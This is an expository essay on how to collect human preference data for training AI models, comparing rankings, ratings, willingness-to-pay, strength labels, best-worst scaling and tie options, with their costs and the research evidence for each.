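Ranking concrete answers makes people resolve the conflicts that voting on principles leaves open. A participant who ranks a frank answer above a gentle one shows that frankness mattered more in that case. But OpenAI had to infer the principle from the ranking, and people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout. The result also depends on which answers are compared. If one answer to each prompt was plainly worse than the rest, people's rankings would match those based on the Model Spec on many pairs, even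 if the two differed on every contentious pair.

The two exercises used different participants and questions and took place two years apart, so comparing their results can't show what effect the format had. Either company could measure that effect by randomly assigning half its participants to vote on honesty and kindness as separate principles and the other half to choose between them in a dozen specific cases. If everyone did the other task a few weeks later, the company could also see whether people who endorsed both principles equally had a consistent view of which should take priority.

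## What is lost when only the order is kept

Even if everyone agreed on the best answer to every prompt, a developer would still have to choose a single model, and improving some of its answers can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no number of answer rankings can determine which model to choose.

### One large gain against two small ones

One example compares two models on three prompts. Model A fixes a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better style on the other two, each an improvement worth 0.2. Model B wins two of the three prompts, but model A is better overall by 100 to 0.4.

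Training can't perfect every answer at once, because models have limited capacity and developers usually keep them close to the original model. Developers therefore have to trade one prompt against another, but an ordering of the answers to each prompt doesn't show how much each prompt matters. Two developers could agree on every ordering and still prefer different models, one for its medical answers and the other for its style. Because their preference data would be identical, any method that uses only this data would give them both the same model, and at least one of them wouldn't get the model they prefer.

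This proves that a method using order alone must sometimes fail, but not that it fails often. If one model gave the best answer to every prompt, the orderings would be enough to identify it. To show that trade-offs are common, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but by the end of the run it had risen on 27% of the examples. Some of those increases may reflect noisy labels or poor generalisation instead of trade-offs.

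Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a stronger result in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat a model as a collection of m strategies, such as answering directly or double-checking, and training as learning which strategy to use on which prompt. For any method that uses only order, there is some goal on which the trained model falls short of the best model by a factor that grows with √m, even with unlimited, error-free labels. In theory, a small number of numerical judgments would remove most of this loss.

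Rankings are most likely to undervalue strategies that do well overall but seldom win individual comparisons. Double-checking, for example, makes many easy answers longer and corrects a few hard ones. Zhao and colleagues had the AI model Gemini 2.0 Pro compare answers to 50 maths and reasoning questions. When both answers were correct, it usually chose the one without a review of earlier steps.

### Strength inferred from how often people choose

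The Bradley-Terry formula estimates the missing strengths by turning the share of people who choose an answer into a reward gap, but that share can measure how obvious an improvement is rather than how important it is. If 99% of people choose the corrected version of an answer, the gap is log(99/1), or about 4.6, whether the correction fixes a typo or a dangerous medical error. If all three prompts in the example had this gap, model B would win by 9.2 to 4.6.

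Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the formula in which the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the total value of the two answers. Answers worth 10 and 5 then give a probability of two-thirds, and so do answers worth 0.2 and 0.1, although one gap is 50 times the other. The usual formula fits the same choices equally well if the rewards are the logarithms of these values. A developer therefore can't tell from the choices, however many there are, which set of numbers to believe.

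Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one choice for each pair, so nobody observes how often one response would be chosen over the other. This is a smaller problem, since a reward model can learn from similar pairs.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged over 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. They reported anecdotally that naming a price took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. One person judged each pair, except in a small shared set, where the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

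Money has an advantage over ratings because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. But the annotators only stated what they would pay. The researchers cite a 2005 review as evidence that stated and real payments are not very different, though few annotators have ever paid for a better answer to someone else's question. The researchers also divided each person's payments by that person's standard deviation, which assumes that all five cared equally strongly overall.

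In one example, an annotator valued replacing "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures at 6.34, but valued a more formal definition of the nuclear family at only 0.13. "#NAME?" is a spreadsheet error message, so the worse answer was probably a data-handling fault. Annotators can evidently tell a large improvement from a small one, though this case was easy.

#### Predicting the payments

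The researchers trained one model on payments and another on choices, then used both to predict payments for new pairs. The model trained on payments had a 56% lower mean squared error. They take this as evidence that payments carry information that choices lack, but the test favours the model trained to predict payments.

The advantage could be large even if the payments were meaningless. Suppose the payments and the choice model's predictions are unrelated, and both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The choice model's mean squared error would be 1 + 1 = 2. A model that predicted zero for every pair would have an error of 1, which is 50% lower, even though its predictions contain no information about which improvements matter. The correlation between predicted and actual payments would be a fairer measure.

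Whitfill and Slocum also report that payments cluster more tightly around the centre than they would under the logistic curve they say Bradley-Terry implies. However, Bradley-Terry assumes that curve for random variation in judging one pair, and their data mixes thousands of pairs.

#### Choosing and training models

The best evidence for payments comes from a smaller experiment. Annotators judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the model the annotator preferred, or either model in a tie, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, so order alone was usually enough. In those 48, payments were right in 44 and choices in 16, counting both as right in the 12 ties. The same annotators gave the payments and the overall verdicts, so some may have reached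 their verdicts by adding up their payments.

The researchers then trained full models on the real annotations.

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
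| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged importance and sorted the differences into substance and style. As the theory predicts, there were gains on important pairs and losses on style. But guessing would score 50% in the first row, so neither model had learned much about which answers people prefer. The results also changed sharply with a setting that controls how far training can move the model. At one value, the scores in the first row were 50% and 65%, and at another they were both 34%.

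The benefit was larger in a simulation where another reward model supplied the exact size of each improvement. Training on those sizes produced 50% more average reward than training on the winners alone. Unlike the simulated labels, human payments contain errors.

### When comparing beats scoring

Those errors are the main argument for collecting choices. People have different response styles, and they often find it hard to put a number on what they see. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers each, randomly assigning people to give numbers or to compare pairs. They converted the numbers into choices so they could measure errors the same way for both groups.

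| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Comparing had a lower error than rating on every task. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure disagreement between workers. These tasks are also the most like judging AI answers, and the two formats differ by only five and two points on them.

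A single comparison contains less information than a number, so fewer errors don't guarantee a better final estimate. Suppose people make n judgments of d items, spread evenly. If the random error in each score has variance s², the average squared error in the estimated values is:

error from scores = d × s² / n

With 100 ratings of ten answers and a variance of 1, the error is 0.1. For comparisons with error variance c², Shah and colleagues show that the corresponding figure is:

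error from comparisons = K × d × c² / n

K depends on how far apart the items are relative to the noise. Comparing is better than rating when K × c² is less than s². The number of judgments and the number of items cancel out, so collecting more data doesn't change which format is better. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

A developer can't work out from the theory where the threshold lies, because the upper and lower bounds on K differ by a factor of at least 400,000. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers. This works for distances between cities, but not for advice about a friend's novel, which has no known answer to check against.

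Their result is compatible with the impossibility proof. Comparisons can recover the relative distances between cities because a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. In ordinary preference data, annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects one prompt to another. The theory also assumes that people make more errors when items are closer in value, and that assumption fails for the typo and the medical error.

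#### What arbitrary scores still reveal

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that more than the order of each person's scores can be worth keeping, even if people use numbers in arbitrary ways. The lenient annotator from earlier would give answer X a 7 and answer Y a 6, and the harsh one would give them 5 and 3. If each rates one answer, assigned at random, the scores for X and Y are either 7 and 3 or 5 and 6, so choosing the higher score picks X, the answer both prefer, only half the time.

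Wang and Shah instead choose the higher score with a probability that rises with the gap:

probability = (1 + w) / 2, where w = gap / (1 + gap)

For scores of 7 and 3, the gap is 4 and the rule correctly chooses X 90% of the time. For scores of 5 and 6, the gap is 1 and the rule chooses X only 25% of the time. On average it is right 57.5% of the time. The rule beats a coin toss for any two scales on which better answers get higher scores, because the gap is smaller when the worse answer has the higher score.

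The practical benefit for preference data is small. Both annotators would have chosen X if they had compared it with Y. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdwork, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

### What pooled choices add up to

Pooling annotators' choices also hides how much different people care about the same prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when annotators disagree, a reward model fitted with Bradley-Terry orders answers by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. In preference data, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

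Their example is a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers a response's value by 1 point for the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. Mentioning it adds 9.2 points on average but loses 80% of comparisons, so training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

Averaging ratings would keep the grant if both groups used the scale in the same way. But ratings can also understate strong preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, two ratings can differ by at most 6 points, so the average advantage would shrink from 9.2 to at most 0.4.

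The Borda count doesn't always follow the majority either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, even though a majority ranks blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. The answers a developer includes in the comparisons can therefore change which one training favours, even if nobody's preferences change.

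Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as their average value when people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition does not hold for the grant, which matters a great deal to some people and hardly at all to others. They also note that giving less weight to extreme views can be an advantage, since a small group with extreme preferences could otherwise dominate.

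The proof of the Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that training follows the majority preference on each pair when only one person labels it. The Borda result may therefore describe many real datasets poorly.

Choices can still reveal where people disagree. HH-RLHF combines comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds scored the unsafe answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained another model to estimate a range of possible rewards for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of that range. This reduced the unsafe share to 13.4% and accuracy on helpfulness from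 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Strength labels

A label such as "much better" could separate the medical error from the typo without asking for a price. If the medical fix counts as 3 and each style improvement as 1, model A wins 3 to 2. But a scale this short compresses large differences. Four style improvements would outweigh the medical fix, whereas at the original values it would take more than 500 style improvements to do so.

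Developers have had mixed results with labels of preference strength. Meta used four levels of strength in *Llama 2* (2023) and required a larger gap between the two answers' rewards when the preference was stronger. This made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear winner, but also pushed its scores towards the extremes. Meta dropped the requirement in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) because the benefit shrank as the data grew, though it still filtered out pairs of similar answers.

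Wang and colleagues found no overall benefit on RewardBench from requiring larger gaps between scores. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.6% on safety but fell from 97.9% to 94.8% on reasoning. Multiplying the loss by the strength label improved overall accuracy. But because RewardBench compares only answers to the same prompt, a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give two style improvements more combined reward than a medical fix.

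The meaning of the label also matters. Liu and colleagues found that finer labels made reward models more accurate, but they define a label by the share of people who would prefer the answer. An obvious typo and a dangerous medical error can again get the same label under that definition.

### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators can also compare answers to different prompts, but ordinary pairs only compare answers to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that such pairs can't show whether a reward of 4 on one prompt is better than a reward of 2 on another. This is because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

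Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, showed people and GPT-3.5-Turbo two answers to different prompts and asked which better served its own prompt. When both answers had won, or both had lost, against another answer to the same prompt, annotators still picked a winner 71% of the time. For example, one person preferred advice to bathe an itchy dog over a chatbot's refusal to suggest a chili recipe, although both answers had lost their earlier comparisons. People agreed with each other somewhat less often when comparing answers to different prompts than answers to the same prompt (62% versus 69% for summaries, and 68.8% versus 70.1% for general questions).

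Adding these comparisons raised the trained model's win rate by 5.2 points for summaries and 3.3 points for general questions, but it also doubled the amount of preference data. When the total was held constant, mixing both kinds of data still raised the win rate for summaries by 4.2 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the gains may partly reflect its biases.

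Ranking answers across prompts shows which of two improvements is larger only in some cases. If the faulty medical answer ranks below both style answers and the corrected one ranks above both, the medical improvement must be larger, assuming one scale applies to all four. If both medical answers rank below both style answers, the order doesn't show which improvement is larger. Judging answers by how well they serve their own prompts also leaves out how much each prompt matters, so a perfect limerick may rank above a slightly flawed answer about a drug dose.

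Comparing the improvements themselves is more direct. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged which of two preferences was stronger. Such judgments could show that fixing the medical error matters more than either style improvement, but not whether it matters more than both together. If the medical fix is worth 5 and each style improvement is worth 3, model B wins by 6 to 5. If the medical fix is worth 7 instead, the order of the improvements is the same, but model A wins by 7 to 6.

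## Combining formats, and what each costs

Having annotators both rank and rate items in the same task can recover some of the information that each format misses on its own. Survey researchers devised most of the procedures for doing this, usually to stop people from rating every value near the top of the scale. Most of the evidence comes from lists of values, so applying it to AI answers is an inference.

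### Ranking first, then rating

Suppose the model writes a fourth answer to the question about the friend's novel, answer D, which advises asking the friend what kind of feedback she wants. In a rank-then-rate task, the annotator first ranks the four answers from best to worst, say B, A, D, C. After working on something else for a few minutes, the annotator rates each answer from 1 to 7. Ranking makes the annotator look for differences. The ratings, perhaps 6, 5, 5 and 2, show how large the differences are and whether the best answer is any good.

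Beatty, Martin and colleagues, in *Improving Value Ratings*, tested this on 788 students and 421 of their parents in four countries. One group ranked nine values, did an unrelated task and then rated the values on a nine-point scale. The other group only rated them. The table shows the percentage of people who gave the same rating to at least five of the nine values.

| Country | Students, rating only | Students, ranking first | Parents, rating only | Parents, ranking first |
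|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 49.8% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| France | 17.9% | 4.4% | 23.3% | 19.2% |
| Denmark | 30.4% | 12.0% | 21.6% | 18.4% |
| Germany | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

The drop was statistically significant among students in every country except France, which had the smallest sample, but it wasn't significant among parents in any country. Beatty and colleagues suggest that students had thought less about their values, or that parents, who answered at home, had time to read the whole list before rating anything. Under either explanation, ranking first helps people who haven't already compared the items, such as annotators who normally see one answer at a time.

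More varied ratings aren't necessarily better, though. Someone who arbitrarily ranked honesty above kindness may later rate honesty higher just to be consistent. The unrelated task should weaken that effect but can't rule it out. The study also didn't check whether the more varied ratings predicted anything else about the students.

### Picking the best and worst, then rating

A shorter version omits the full ranking. The annotator reads all four answers, marks B as the best and C as the worst without having to rank A against D, and then rates all four.

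The marketing researchers John McCarty and L. J. Shrum compared both procedures with plain rating in two experiments published in 1997. Ratings varied more and crowded less at the top of the scale when people picked first or ranked first. This held for two lists of values, for 9 and 18 items, and for scales of 1 to 10 and 0 to 100. Picking first also improved the fit of their model of how the values group together.

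In mail surveys of the general population, McCarty and Shrum found that having people pick among values before rating them strengthened the links between their ratings and other survey measures. Stronger links are better evidence of real distinctions between values than a fall in identical ratings, because arbitrary distinctions should weaken those links.

Picking first may help less with a long list. The Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire, lists 57 values. People choose and rate the most important one, then the one they most oppose or care least about, and then rate the other 55 from −1 to 7. Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, gave it to 202 Australians and averaged the ratings into ten broader values. Eight of the ten averages were above the midpoint, and four were exactly 4.36. The averages might have been even closer together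 if people had rated without picking first, but the study had no group that did so.

With both procedures, a bad AI answer may get a high rating. If all four answers give bad medical advice, an annotator who has just picked the best of them may rate it a 6 because it looks good next to the others. Hsee's experiments with dictionaries and CD players suggest this could happen, though none of these studies tested it. A developer who needs to know whether an answer is safe should collect the rating before the annotator sees any alternatives.

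*Beyond Labels* (2026) adds a threshold to a ranking more simply. People ordered words from most negative to most positive, then moved a bar to separate the negative words from the positive ones. An annotator could likewise rank four answers and draw a line below the last one that is good enough to send, or above all four if none is. The annotator still sees the answers together, so where they draw the line may depend on the quality of the set.

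### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling uses only the picks and drops the ratings. The annotator sees several items, usually four, and marks the best and the worst. With B best and C worst, two clicks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only A against D. To score a larger collection, the researcher shows each item in several different sets and calculates:

score = share of times chosen best − share of times chosen worst

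An item that people chose as best in 40 of 80 appearances and worst in 8 scores 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both formats to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. They split each format's judgments into random halves and compared the order of the terms between the two halves. With about 32,000 judgments in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments.

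The gap was much wider for awkward phrases. For positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. These phrases had fairly similar scores, which lowers any correlation, but it would do so for both formats. AI answers are harder to judge than two-word phrases, so the advantage could extend to them.

These comparisons hold the number of judgments constant, not the time. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) cite a finding that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as putting a text into a category. The finding comes from a study of bias in workplace writing, *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks*, in which Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) warn that best-worst scaling may be impractical. If the same ratio held for Kiritchenko and Mohammad's words, 30% as many judgments would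 take 1.35 times as long as the ratings (0.30 × 4.5). At 30% as many judgments, best-worst scaling would save time only if each judgment took less than 3.3 times as long as a rating.

Han and colleagues argue for rating on these grounds. They developed a version of best-worst scaling that sorts items into progressively finer groups, reaching 27 after three rounds, but each round requires paying people to judge the whole collection again. When ten people rated each of 100 product reviews with a slider, their average ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. The slider was also the fastest of the six rating formats tested.

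Product reviews are an easy case, since most make it clear whether the reviewer liked the product. When Han and colleagues used the same slider for chatbot replies, different people's ratings correlated at only about 0.3. They didn't collect best-worst judgments of those replies, so the study can't show which format works better for them.

#### Best-worst scores for values

Lee and colleagues also gave 404 people a best-worst version of the Schwartz survey, which had 11 short lists of values to judge instead of 57 values to rate. Compared with the ratings, the best-worst scores more closely matched Schwartz's theory of which values go together. The questionnaire took 12 minutes less on average, but much of that difference probably came from having fewer questions, and the researchers didn't time individual questions.

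They write that the best-worst method achieved its results "without any loss of information", unlike ratings corrected for each person's average. This is wrong because every list has one best and one worst, so each person's scores add up to zero and, like ranks, don't show how much the person cares about the values overall. The corrected ratings also linked values to the expected behaviours about as well as the best-worst scores did.

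### Scaled paired comparisons

In a scaled paired comparison, respondents say which of two values matters more and by how much. Ten values make 45 pairs, too many for most surveys, so each respondent can compare a random subset, and the researcher estimates the rest from the overall pattern.

*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) compared this method with ratings in a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy, with identically worded items. The comparisons took longer but were more reliable. They also had higher construct validity, meaning that their scores' relationships with other measures were closer to what theory predicts. The study was exploratory and covered only one set of values. All of those values were popular, and ratings work least well for popular values.

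AI developers already use this format when they ask annotators to choose a response and label how strongly they prefer it. The survey result gives developers some reason to keep the strength label, but the study didn't separate the label's effect from the effect of comparing values in pairs.

### Ties, "both bad" and "don't know"

An annotator who sees no difference between two answers has to guess unless the form offers a tie. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators prefer B, 20 prefer A and 40 see no difference. If those 40 have to guess, B wins 60 to 40 on average, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of 0.41. If they can declare a tie and the developer counts it as half a win for each answer, the result is the same but without the random noise. If the developer discards the ties, B wins 40 to 20 and the gap rises to 0.69, so the rule for handling ties can matter more than whether the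 form offers them.

If 30% of annotators press "tie" without reading, counting ties as half wins shrinks the gap to 0.28. Forcing those people to choose would have the same effect, since they would click at random. The tie button does harm when people use it who would otherwise have looked harder. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports a similar warning by the psychologist Norman Feather that making a task easier may reduce people's willingness to make hard decisions about their values. A developer can test for this by giving only half the annotators a tie button and including pairs with a small but definite difference, such as one wrong date. If people with the button miss the difference more often, the button is reducing their effort.

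A "both bad" option lets annotators record that neither answer is acceptable, which a tie doesn't show. They might use it when both answers tell a user with chest pain to wait until Monday. But one answer may be much more dangerous than the other, and the "both bad" label doesn't record which. If annotators instead pick the better answer first and then mark whether it is good enough to send, the data include both judgments for one extra click.

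A "don't know" option makes most sense when an annotator lacks knowledge. Krosnick found that people who chose "no opinion" in surveys often gave valid answers when pressed, but an annotator who can't read a chemical formula can only guess. The option avoids that guess and lets the developer send the item to a specialist. But it is also the quickest way for someone paid by the item to get through a difficult task. Asking for a reason, such as "I don't know the subject" or "the answers are too close", makes this shortcut less attractive and distinguishes missing expertise from a tie.

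### How long a judgment takes

*The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate by Munson and McIntyre (1979) that ranking values takes three times as long as rating them. People can read a value such as "honest" in a second, so most of that time goes into deciding. Reading takes up a much larger share of the time when annotators judge AI answers.

Two studies have timed people judging AI answers. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged 100 items for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, then explained their reasoning aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators read background the length of a source document and two long answers. In some of the timed tasks, they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and said why.

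| Task | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the most positive of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | *Beyond Labels* |
| Rank four words and divide positive from negative | 17 seconds | *Beyond Labels* |
| Rate one image caption | 10.2 seconds | *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* |
| Choose between two captions for one image | 9.5 seconds | *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* |
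| Give one categorical judgment of a chatbot's response | 56 to 57 seconds | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| The same, with spoken reasons | 5.5 to 6 minutes | *PERSONAJUDGE* |
| Choose between two long AI answers | 7 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues |
| The same, with marked passages and reasons | 7.6 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues |

The figures for words come from lines fitted to response times. In the caption study, only four of the eight participants chose between two captions for the same image faster than they rated one, though the study concludes that comparing is faster than rating. It also cites a study of art in which ratings took 27 seconds and comparisons took 10, so comparing may save more time when the judgment is hard and the items are quick to take in.

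The time needed to collect annotators' reasons depends on the method. Having annotators explain their choices aloud multiplied the time by about six, while having them mark passages added only 9%, perhaps because they had already done the reading. CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the passages annotators disliked, then trained an assistant to prefer the revisions. People preferred its answers to those of an assistant trained on the plain choices. Some of that gain may come from the rewriting, so the result doesn't show that the marks are better judgments than the choices.

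Measuring time instead of counting judgments can also change which format looks most efficient. In simulations for *Beyond Labels*, a program learned to classify words as positive or negative with 75% accuracy from 196 rankings of four words, about 500 picks from four words, or about 1,300 single labels. Ranking therefore needed 85% fewer judgments than labeling. But if a single label takes 4.6 seconds, as the fitted line for picks implies for one word, the labels take about 101 minutes, the rankings 57 and the picks 54. Ranking then takes 44% less time than labeling, and picking takes about as long as ranking.

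### A budget for 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with four answers each. Rating every answer once takes 4,000 ratings, comparing every pair of answers to the same prompt takes 6,000 choices, and ranking each set of four takes 1,000 rankings. The calculation below assumes that annotators earn $20 an hour and take 10 seconds to read a prompt and 30 seconds to read an answer of about 120 words. After reading, they are assumed to take 10 seconds to rate an answer or choose between two, 20 seconds to pick the best and worst of four, and 30 seconds to rank all four. Rating all four straight after ranking them is assumed to add 20 seconds.

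The developer also asks the same people about 5% of the prompts (50) a second time, which adds 200 ratings, 300 pairs or 50 rankings.

| Purchase | Judgments, with repeats | Seconds each | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, one answer at a time | 4,200 | 50 | 58 | $1,167 |
| Every pair | 6,300 | 80 | 140 | $2,800 |
| Full rankings | 1,050 | 160 | 47 | $933 |
| Best-and-worst picks | 1,050 | 150 | 44 | $875 |
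| Rankings followed by ratings | 1,050 | 180 | 53 | $1,050 |

Ranking four answers together takes less reading than the other formats because the annotator reads the prompt and each answer once. Rating the answers separately requires reading the prompt four times, and comparing every pair requires reading each answer three times.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Rankings cost more than separate ratings once ordering four answers takes more than 70 seconds. If ranking took three times as long as rating overall, as Munson and McIntyre estimated for values, the rankings would cost $3,500. If each pair took seven minutes, as it did with the long answers, comparing every pair would cost about $14,700. A pilot with 20 prompts in each format would give a developer better figures than any of these studies.

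#### What the money buys

The 4,000 ratings show how good each answer seemed, including whether all four were bad. They also imply a ranking of the answers to each prompt, with ties. But if a different person rates each answer, a worse answer can score higher because its annotator was lenient. Having one person rate all four answers, at different times, avoids this.

Each of the 6,000 pairs is judged separately, so a careless click spoils only one judgment. The judgments can also reveal contradictions. If one person judges all six pairs of four answers, frequent cycles are a warning sign, because random choices would form a consistent order only 37.5% of the time. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) treats a full set of pairs from every annotator as the best choice for almost any purpose when cost doesn't matter, and ranking small groups as one way to save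 money.

The 1,000 rankings imply the same 6,000 pairs for a third of the price, but one careless ranking can spoil six pairs at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle that would reveal the carelessness. The developer could spend the savings on more annotators, since the $2,800 that buys one judgment of every pair would also pay for three people to rank the answers to every prompt. This is usually better, because a single judgment can't show whether others would agree.

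Measuring how widely opinions differ costs far more. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings of each of 750 AI answers and found that people agreed much more about some answers than others. Collecting 25 ratings of each of the 4,000 answers in this budget would cost about $27,800, so it makes more sense to collect that many for a small sample.

#### What the repeats buy

The 50 repeated prompts show how often people change their minds. Each should reappear several days later with its answers in a new order. Kiritchenko and Mohammad asked people to rate 180 terms twice, with a gap of anything from a few minutes to a few days. The rating changed 37% of the time, and those changes averaged 1.27 points on a nine-point scale. Changes were more common after longer gaps.

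Collecting second judgments on all the answers to a prompt, instead of on a scattered 5% of answers, lets the developer compare formats by counting how many of the 300 pairs keep their order. If 70% do, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if the pairs were independent. Pairs from the same prompt are related, so the true margin is larger, and could be as much as 13 points if each prompt counted as only one observation. A sample this size can therefore reveal a very poor format but can't separate two decent ones.

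### Costs other than pay

Ranking takes more concentration, and tired people make worse judgments in any format. Beatty and colleagues warn that ranking can increase fatigue and inattention. *Artificial Hivemind* kept sessions short, with 15 ratings or 20 comparisons in each. Short sessions mean recruiting more people or paying them to return, and the budget above includes neither.

Some people can't or won't do the harder task of ranking. *Rankers Versus Tickers*, by Hemais and Liddell, describes a mail survey in which many people who were asked to rank their first three options ticked options instead. In the word study for *Beyond Labels*, 83 people passed the attention checks for picking but only 63 passed those for ranking, although most participants did both tasks. Interviewers may prevent such losses. In the 1980 survey of parents, which used interviewers, about as many parents per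 group completed the rankings as the ratings.

If the annotators who struggle with rankings have less education or a different first language, excluding them also gives their preferences less weight in the finished assistant. An online form that rejects ticks and missing ranks doesn't solve this, because someone who finds the task too hard can still drag the answers into any order.

Mixed procedures are also harder to analyze, because they need both the corrections for rankings and the corrections for ratings. Annotators may also contradict themselves by ranking B above A and then rating A higher. The developer has to decide in advance which judgment counts, or pay for a third question asking the annotator to choose between them. At this scale, a few hours of an engineer's time could easily cost more than the $233 difference between ratings and rankings.

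### Choosing a format by purpose

A developer with several purposes may need several formats, perhaps rankings for most prompts and separate ratings for the risky ones. The table combines evidence from surveys and judgments of AI answers. Each check uses one of the four tests of a considered judgment to detect the most likely mistake in that format.

| Purpose | Format | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
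| Setting a threshold for harm | Ratings of single answers, with every point labelled in words | A ranking can't show whether even the top answer is safe | Reword the question for some annotators, and see whether the same answers stay above the threshold |
| Choosing between good answers | Rankings or best-and-worst picks, or pairs if the answers are long | Ratings of good answers often tie near the top of the scale | Repeat 5% of prompts after several days in a new order, and count the reversals |
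| Finding trade-offs among values | Choices between concrete answers that bring the values into conflict | People can sincerely endorse both values in the abstract | See whether the choices predict what the same person chooses in new cases with the same conflict |
| Measuring strength of preference | Choices with a strength label, plus willingness to pay for a small sample | A bare choice gives a typo and a dangerous medical error the same weight | Show annotators two of their own "much better" choices, and ask whether they stand by both labels and which improvement matters more |
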